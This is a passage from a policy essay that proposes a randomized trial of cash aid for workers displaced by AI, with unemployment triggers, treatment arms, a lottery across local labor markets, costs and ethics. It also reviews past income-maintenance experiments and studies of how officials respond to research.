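An independent archive could store participants' identities separately from their answers and link them to tax records every few years. A public version could omit exact birth dates to reduce the risk of someone identifying a family the way Price and Song did. Follow-up should continue into participants' fifties and sixties if possible, because the largest earnings losses in Seattle and Denver appeared at those ages.

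### What GAO recommended in 1981

GAO had identified several of these problems by 1981. It found no evidence that the planners had systematically asked members of Congress or other likely users what they needed to know. The four experiments had no overall plan, and the department had no formal procedures for monitoring the contractors or releasing their findings. The work lasted 14 years and involved two agencies and five contractors, but the department's project staff was small and changed often.

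GAO told the department to summarize the results of all four experiments in plain language for legislators and program managers, and to share with other agencies the lessons about running experiments. It also advised Congress that whenever it authorized similar research, it should require agencies to identify the users, their needs and the expected results, set standards for monitoring progress, and explain in advance how they would release interim and final results.

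The department generally agreed, but objected that comprehensive planning can be impractical and can inhibit research. The objection has some merit, since no planner in 1967 could have known that Congress would be arguing about marriage in 1978. But GAO was asking planners only to keep checking what users wanted to know, not to predict the debate. A planner who had done so might have heard from Moynihan, who was already complaining in January 1970 that OEO had learned nothing about family breakup.

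GAO gave advice mostly about management and had not reviewed the experiments' methods in detail. It judged the findings on work to be "about as sound as could be expected" without testing whether random assignment had succeeded in each city. Better communication would have spread the Seattle results more widely without correcting any errors in them. Balance tests, public data and a second team help find and correct such errors.

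### A trial ready to start when layoffs rise

Setting up a large trial takes a year or more, so a government that waits for a wave of layoffs will get its results too late. It could instead prepare everything in advance and begin the trial when the conditions set out in a published rule are met.

Senator Bennet's office's *UI Section by Section Summary* (2025) describes a bill with two rules for extending unemployment benefits that a trial could borrow. The extension starts when the three-month average unemployment rate reaches 5.5%, or when the national average is at least 0.5 points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. If that low were 4.1%, the rate in October 2026, the second rule would start the trial at 4.6%. The trial needs both rules because losses from AI could build slowly. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points a year, the second rule would never apply, and unemployment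 would take three and a half years to rise from 4.1% to 5.5%.

The number of people claiming unemployment benefits would be a worse trigger. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, reports that claims have not risen along with unemployment in 2026. So far, AI seems to reduce hiring more than it causes layoffs, so it is possible that neither rule will ever apply. The plan should therefore set a latest start date, perhaps two years after preparations finish.

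Adults could join if they had lost a job in the past six months or had been looking for their first one for at least three. They would not have to prove that AI caused their unemployment. The researchers would record each person's occupation and compare those more and less exposed to AI, as specified in the pre-analysis plan. Including first-time job seekers matters because unemployment insurance mostly excludes them. Equitable Growth notes that when Congress temporarily extended unemployment benefits to freelancers and gig workers in 2020, the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88%.

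In large cities, a lottery would divide participants into three equal groups:

- The cash group receives $1,000 a month for a year, whether or not they find work.
- The job seekers' group receives $1,500 a month for up to a year, but the payments stop when they take a job.
- The control group receives only the aid that the law already provides, plus $50 a month for answering surveys.

If people in the job seekers' group spend an average of eight months out of work, both kinds of aid cost $12,000 per person. The actual cost will depend on how fast people find jobs, so the report should give results per dollar as well as per person. To reliably detect a 3-percentage-point difference in employment rates between any two groups, the trial would need about 4,200 people in each of its three groups, or 12,600 in all.

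Other alternatives are worth testing too. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a center-left think tank, proposes federal wage insurance, and *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) offers another scheme with its costs worked out. But testing each one would take another 4,200 people and about $50 million, and the planners of the 1970s experiments weakened them by spreading their samples over too many options.

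### Assigning whole local labor markets

A lottery among individuals cannot show whether other people take the jobs that recipients turn down. The trial also needs a lottery among places to test that. Suppose 80 small labor markets volunteer, each with about 1,000 eligible job seekers, and a lottery picks 40 of the markets. In each chosen market, the trial offers cash to 800 of the 1,000 job seekers and not to the other 200. The other 40 markets get no cash.

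Without the trial, 600 of every 1,000 job seekers would find work within a year. In the trial, recipients are 4 percentage points less likely to find work than the non-recipients around them. Two very different situations could produce that gap.

| | Recipients who find work | Non-recipients in the same place | Job seekers in places without cash | Total jobs filled per 1,000 in places with cash |
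| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Others take every job that recipients turn down | 59.2% | 63.2% | 60% | 600 |
| Nobody takes those jobs | 56% | 60% | 60% | 568 |

An ordinary trial would find the same 4-point gap in both cases. The second lottery lets researchers tell them apart by comparing non-recipients across places, where the difference would be 3.2 points in the first case and zero in the second. If the share of job seekers who find work normally has a standard deviation of 4 points across places, 40 places in each group are enough to reliably detect a difference of 2.5 points. That is only slightly below 3.2 points, and the actual difference would be smaller than 3.2 because people who already have jobs, or who move in from elsewhere, would also take some of the vacancies.

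Running both lotteries after enrollment, on the same day, keeps people from joining or staying away because they know the outcome.

| Time after the trigger | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Year before | Sponsors and critics agree on thresholds; researchers file the plan; states sign data agreements and protect participants' other benefits; places volunteer |
| Months 1–3 | Staff enroll participants everywhere and collect the first survey |
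| End of month 3 | Both lotteries and the balance test |
| Months 4–15 | Payments |
| Month 13 | Interim report on the first six months |
| Month 21 | Main report, after a second team has reproduced it |
| Years 3, 5, 10 and 20 | Follow-up in tax and benefit records |

### Ethics, cost and speed

A lottery is a fair way to share money that can't reach everyone, even though some people who have just lost their jobs would get $50 a month while others get $1,000. It is fair only if the control group keeps every benefit it would otherwise have had. If Congress passes new aid during the trial, both groups must get it. Withholding aid to protect a study would be indefensible, even though the new aid could make the effects of the payments harder to measure, as New Jersey's new welfare program did in 1969.

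Researchers should tell participants about possible harms before they agree to take part, including the uncertain finding that parents in Seattle and Denver had lower earnings decades after their payments ended. People in the chosen towns who never signed up may face more or less competition for jobs, and researchers cannot ask each of them for consent. Their elected local governments would have to decide for them, after a public meeting.

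The sponsor must also be able to make every payment it promises. GAO reports that the government enrolled about 200 Seattle and Denver families in a plan meant to run until 1991, then ended it early because funding was uncertain. Putting the full year of payments into a separate account before sending the first check would prevent this.

Payments to the cash and job seekers' groups in the cities would cost about $101 million, and paying 800 people in each of 40 places would cost another $384 million. The US experiments of the 1970s spent 72% of their money on things other than payments, but computerized records and much larger payments should lower that share. If research and administration added a fifth to the cost of payments, the trial would cost a little under $600 million, about 5% of the $12 billion needed to pay a million unemployed people $1,000 a month for a year. A sponsor that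 could not afford this could run only the city lottery, and would learn how recipients respond but not who takes the jobs they leave.

Speed is the harder problem. Nathan points out that the final reports on the New Jersey experiment appeared in late 1973 and 1974, after Nixon's plan had failed. Interim results 13 months after the trigger would still come too late for the first emergency bill, though probably in time for a vote on whether to extend it. Those results would cover only the first months of payments, and people in the Seattle and Denver experiments took years to adjust fully.

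### How officials respond to research

All this effort assumes that officials pay attention to good evidence. A few experiments have directly tested whether they do, using policies much less controversial than cash.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 mayors at a national convention in Brazil. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a town was sending such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. Since most invited mayors stayed away, the invitation raised use of the letters by only about 4 points. The session may have worked partly by reminding mayors about tax collection rather than persuading them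 with evidence.

A second experiment tested what kind of evidence 764 Brazilian officials wanted. On average, they gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn the results of a study on early childhood programs. They valued large studies more than small ones and put more weight on their results, but did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country. About a quarter did not change their beliefs.

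Officials make predictable mistakes when they interpret evidence. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed policymakers, aid staff and researchers, many of them at development bank workshops. Participants gave their expectations about several programs before and after seeing study results with randomly varied estimates and confidence intervals. They revised their expectations more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how precise a result was. As a result, they could end up expecting effects almost 10% larger than someone who weighed the same evidence correctly, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Researchers were not noticeably less biased than policymakers.

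Participants used information about precision better when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. A report on a cash trial should therefore include the number of people behind each result. It's less clear how the bias toward good news would affect a debate about cash, because legislators might disagree about whether a fall in work is good news.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomized trials in which 30 US cities had tested new wording or formats for letters and emails to residents. The cities had helped design the trials and the changes cost little, but they adopted only 27% of the changes. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that seemed to do harm. They adopted changes with larger effects somewhat more often,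 but the difference could have been due to chance.

Adoption depended on whether the city already sent the letter. Cities kept using the trial's version after 14 of the 21 trials (67%) that changed an existing letter, but after only 6 of the 52 (12%) that created a new one. Forecasters had expected a gap of only 11 percentage points. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia, since someone has to organize a new mailing every time. City employees said they most needed their leaders to make adoption a priority, and ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful things.

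Cities did not randomly choose which letters were new, so other differences could explain part of the gap. But the gap is large and persists among trials within the same city. This suggests that a cash trial should pay people through state unemployment offices, so that a successful program already has staff and a payment system when the trial ends. A nonprofit with its own debit cards might start faster but would leave nothing for the state to continue.

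None of these experiments tested whether a pre-analysis plan, a second team or the involvement of opponents makes officials trust a result more. Those steps are worth taking because they make a result more likely to be right, but any claim that they also make it more persuasive is a guess. A trial could test this cheaply by sending legislators' staff different versions of the same summary, only some of which mention the safeguards, and asking how much they believe the findings.

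### Whether values decide anyway

Rainwater doubted that better evidence would have saved the NIT. In his account, the country had become less willing to help poor people by the mid-1970s, and the findings on work and marriage gave "welcome support" to a change that had already happened. He noted that even the most generous plan Burtless simulated would have cost about 1.5% of national income, and that European countries spent far more on social protection without collapsing. He thought that whether the United States should spend that much was mainly a matter of choice.

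Charles Murray, who disagreed with Rainwater about welfare, made the same point in his reply. Milton Friedman had always expected an NIT to reduce work, and liked it because it would replace a complicated set of programs with a simpler one, so the results did not require him to change his mind.

They are right that no trial can determine how much a legislator should care about poor families' incomes compared with their hours of work. Polls from the late 1960s support this, since most people opposed a guaranteed income before any results existed. But evidence has had more influence when politicians already agreed on a goal. Nathan cites state programs in the 1980s that required welfare recipients to look for work, train or take a community job. Politicians in both parties wanted to move people into work but did not know how. One research organization tested these programs by randomly assigning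 more than 35,000 people in eight states, and Nathan thought that these trials, unlike the NIT experiments, met his three conditions.

Helping people who have just been laid off may be closer to that case than to the NIT. Many politicians already support some aid for them, and the open question is whether it should continue after they find a job. A trial can inform that choice, though it would be much less useful in a debate about paying everyone for life.

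### Acting before the trials finish

Members of Congress are already proposing legislation. On October 23, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed letting people collect unemployment benefits for a year, twice as long as now, if unemployment rises sharply, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Many other recent bills focus on training.

Policymakers have good reasons to act now. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues that a stronger safety net reduces the harm of losing a job for any reason. Some gaps in unemployment insurance, such as its exclusion of new graduates, are clear without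 a trial. Waiting also harms people who lose their jobs in the meantime, and opponents can use a call for more research to delay a program indefinitely, as Senator Long did in 1972.

The argument is strongest for extending existing programs, because researchers have studied longer unemployment benefits for decades and Congress can let them expire. It is weaker for a large permanent cash program, because nobody has measured the effects of one on wages, rents and taxes in an American city. If such a program turned out badly, millions of families would already have planned around the money.

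A government can also study a cash program while rolling it out. New programs rarely reach everyone at once, because offices need time to hire staff and process applications. If a state could enroll only half of its eligible workers in the first six months, it could choose who goes first by lottery without reducing the total help it gives. The lottery would add almost nothing to the program's cost, but comparing the two groups would show only the effect of getting the money six months sooner.
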